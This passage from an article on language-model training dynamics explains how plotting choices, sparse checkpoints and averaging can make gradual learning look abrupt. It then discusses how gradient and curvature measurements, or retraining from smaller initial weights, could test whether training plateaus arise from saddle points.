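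A continuous measure can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose the probability of the correct token rises tenfold every 1,000 steps, from 0.0001 to 0.1. Plotted on a linear scale, it stays near zero for 2,000 steps and then rises sharply, while the loss on that token falls steadily by 2.3 nats every 1,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues answer the metric objection by using the probability of the correct token, but plotting the logarithm of that probability would be a stronger test.

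### How spacing and averaging mislead

If an ability improves steadily over 10,000 steps, checkpoints every 1,000 steps will show a gradual rise. But 15 evenly spaced checkpoints in a 143,000-step run are about 10,000 steps apart, so almost the whole rise may fall between two of them, making the ability seem to appear suddenly.

Unevenly spaced checkpoints create another bias. The 26 checkpoints in the OLMo-2 study of comparisons are 1,000 steps apart up to step 10,000 and increasingly far apart after that. A change that takes a given number of steps is therefore more likely to look abrupt late in training than early. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing more often during the run. Baherwani and colleagues, for example, tested for new abilities every ten steps when they trained their own 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps.

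Averaging can hide sudden improvements, as it did for the rarer subtasks in the parity experiments. A new skill that lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.0005 nats. The improvement in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues measured was about 500 times larger. Averaging over prompts or seeds can also turn sudden jumps at different times into one gradual rise.

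Both problems can affect the same study. Averaging over many prompts could hide the jumps on individual prompts, and widely spaced checkpoints could then make the gradual average look like a single jump.

### Has anyone found a large model near a saddle?

None of these studies shows that a large language model passes near even one saddle during training. A sudden improvement is consistent with escape from a saddle, but it could also come after a long search for a weak signal in the data. Progress can also be slow without a saddle. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a "river valley", in which the weights bounce between steep sides while moving slowly along a gently sloping floor.

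If training has stalled near a saddle, the gradient should be much smaller on the plateau than before or after it. To test this, researchers would have to average the gradient over enough data to remove the noise from small batches. But in a language model, other skills may keep improving while one is stuck, so the full gradient need not be small. A more realistic test would measure the gradient only for the weights of the circuit that is about to form. Varre and colleagues' partial circuits suggest that these weights could have almost no gradient while the rest of the model keeps learning.

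The next thing to measure is curvature, but a direction of negative curvature isn't enough to show that a model is near a saddle, because negative curvature may be present throughout ordinary training. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 787 million parameters and found persistent negative curvature in every run. It was weak, with a magnitude less than about a tenth of the largest positive curvature.

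These measurements also take a lot of compute. According to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), even the largest curvature is impractical to measure directly in large language models. The paper proposes a measure that needs less compute, but it approximates the largest positive curvature, so it would not reveal a direction of escape from a saddle.

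*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) gives a more direct test on a small artificial task. In one setting, the curvatures on the plateau ranged from about −0.005 to 2.8. Under gradient flow, movement away from a saddle along a direction with curvature −0.005 would take 200 units of time to grow by a factor of e, so escape would be slow. Successive changes in the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions during the plateau, with an average cosine of 0.04, but the cosine jumped to about 0.8 at the transition. These measurements are much better evidence of a saddle than a flat loss, but they don't show how far the weights were from a critical point.

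To show that, researchers could start from a checkpoint on the plateau and search for nearby weights where the gradient is zero. Predicting where those weights lie from the local slope and curvature alone would be risky, because Cai and colleagues found that such approximations soon diverge from actual training.

Finding a nearby saddle would not confirm the full theory, which also says that a narrower network could replace the one on each plateau. To test this, researchers would have to remove or merge attention heads and neurons at each plateau, check that the outputs stayed almost the same, and show that the smallest number of heads and neurons needed increased at the next step. Singular learning theory offers another way to identify when stages occur, by measuring how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee,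 Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one training example on another can peak or change sign at such stages, but this measurement doesn't show the network's effective width.

The most direct experiment would be to train the same small language model several times from progressively smaller initial weights. If saddles near zero cause its plateaus, the plateaus should lengthen as the theory predicts, while the model still learns each skill comparatively quickly. Public checkpoints cannot provide this evidence because the experiment requires retraining from different initial weights.
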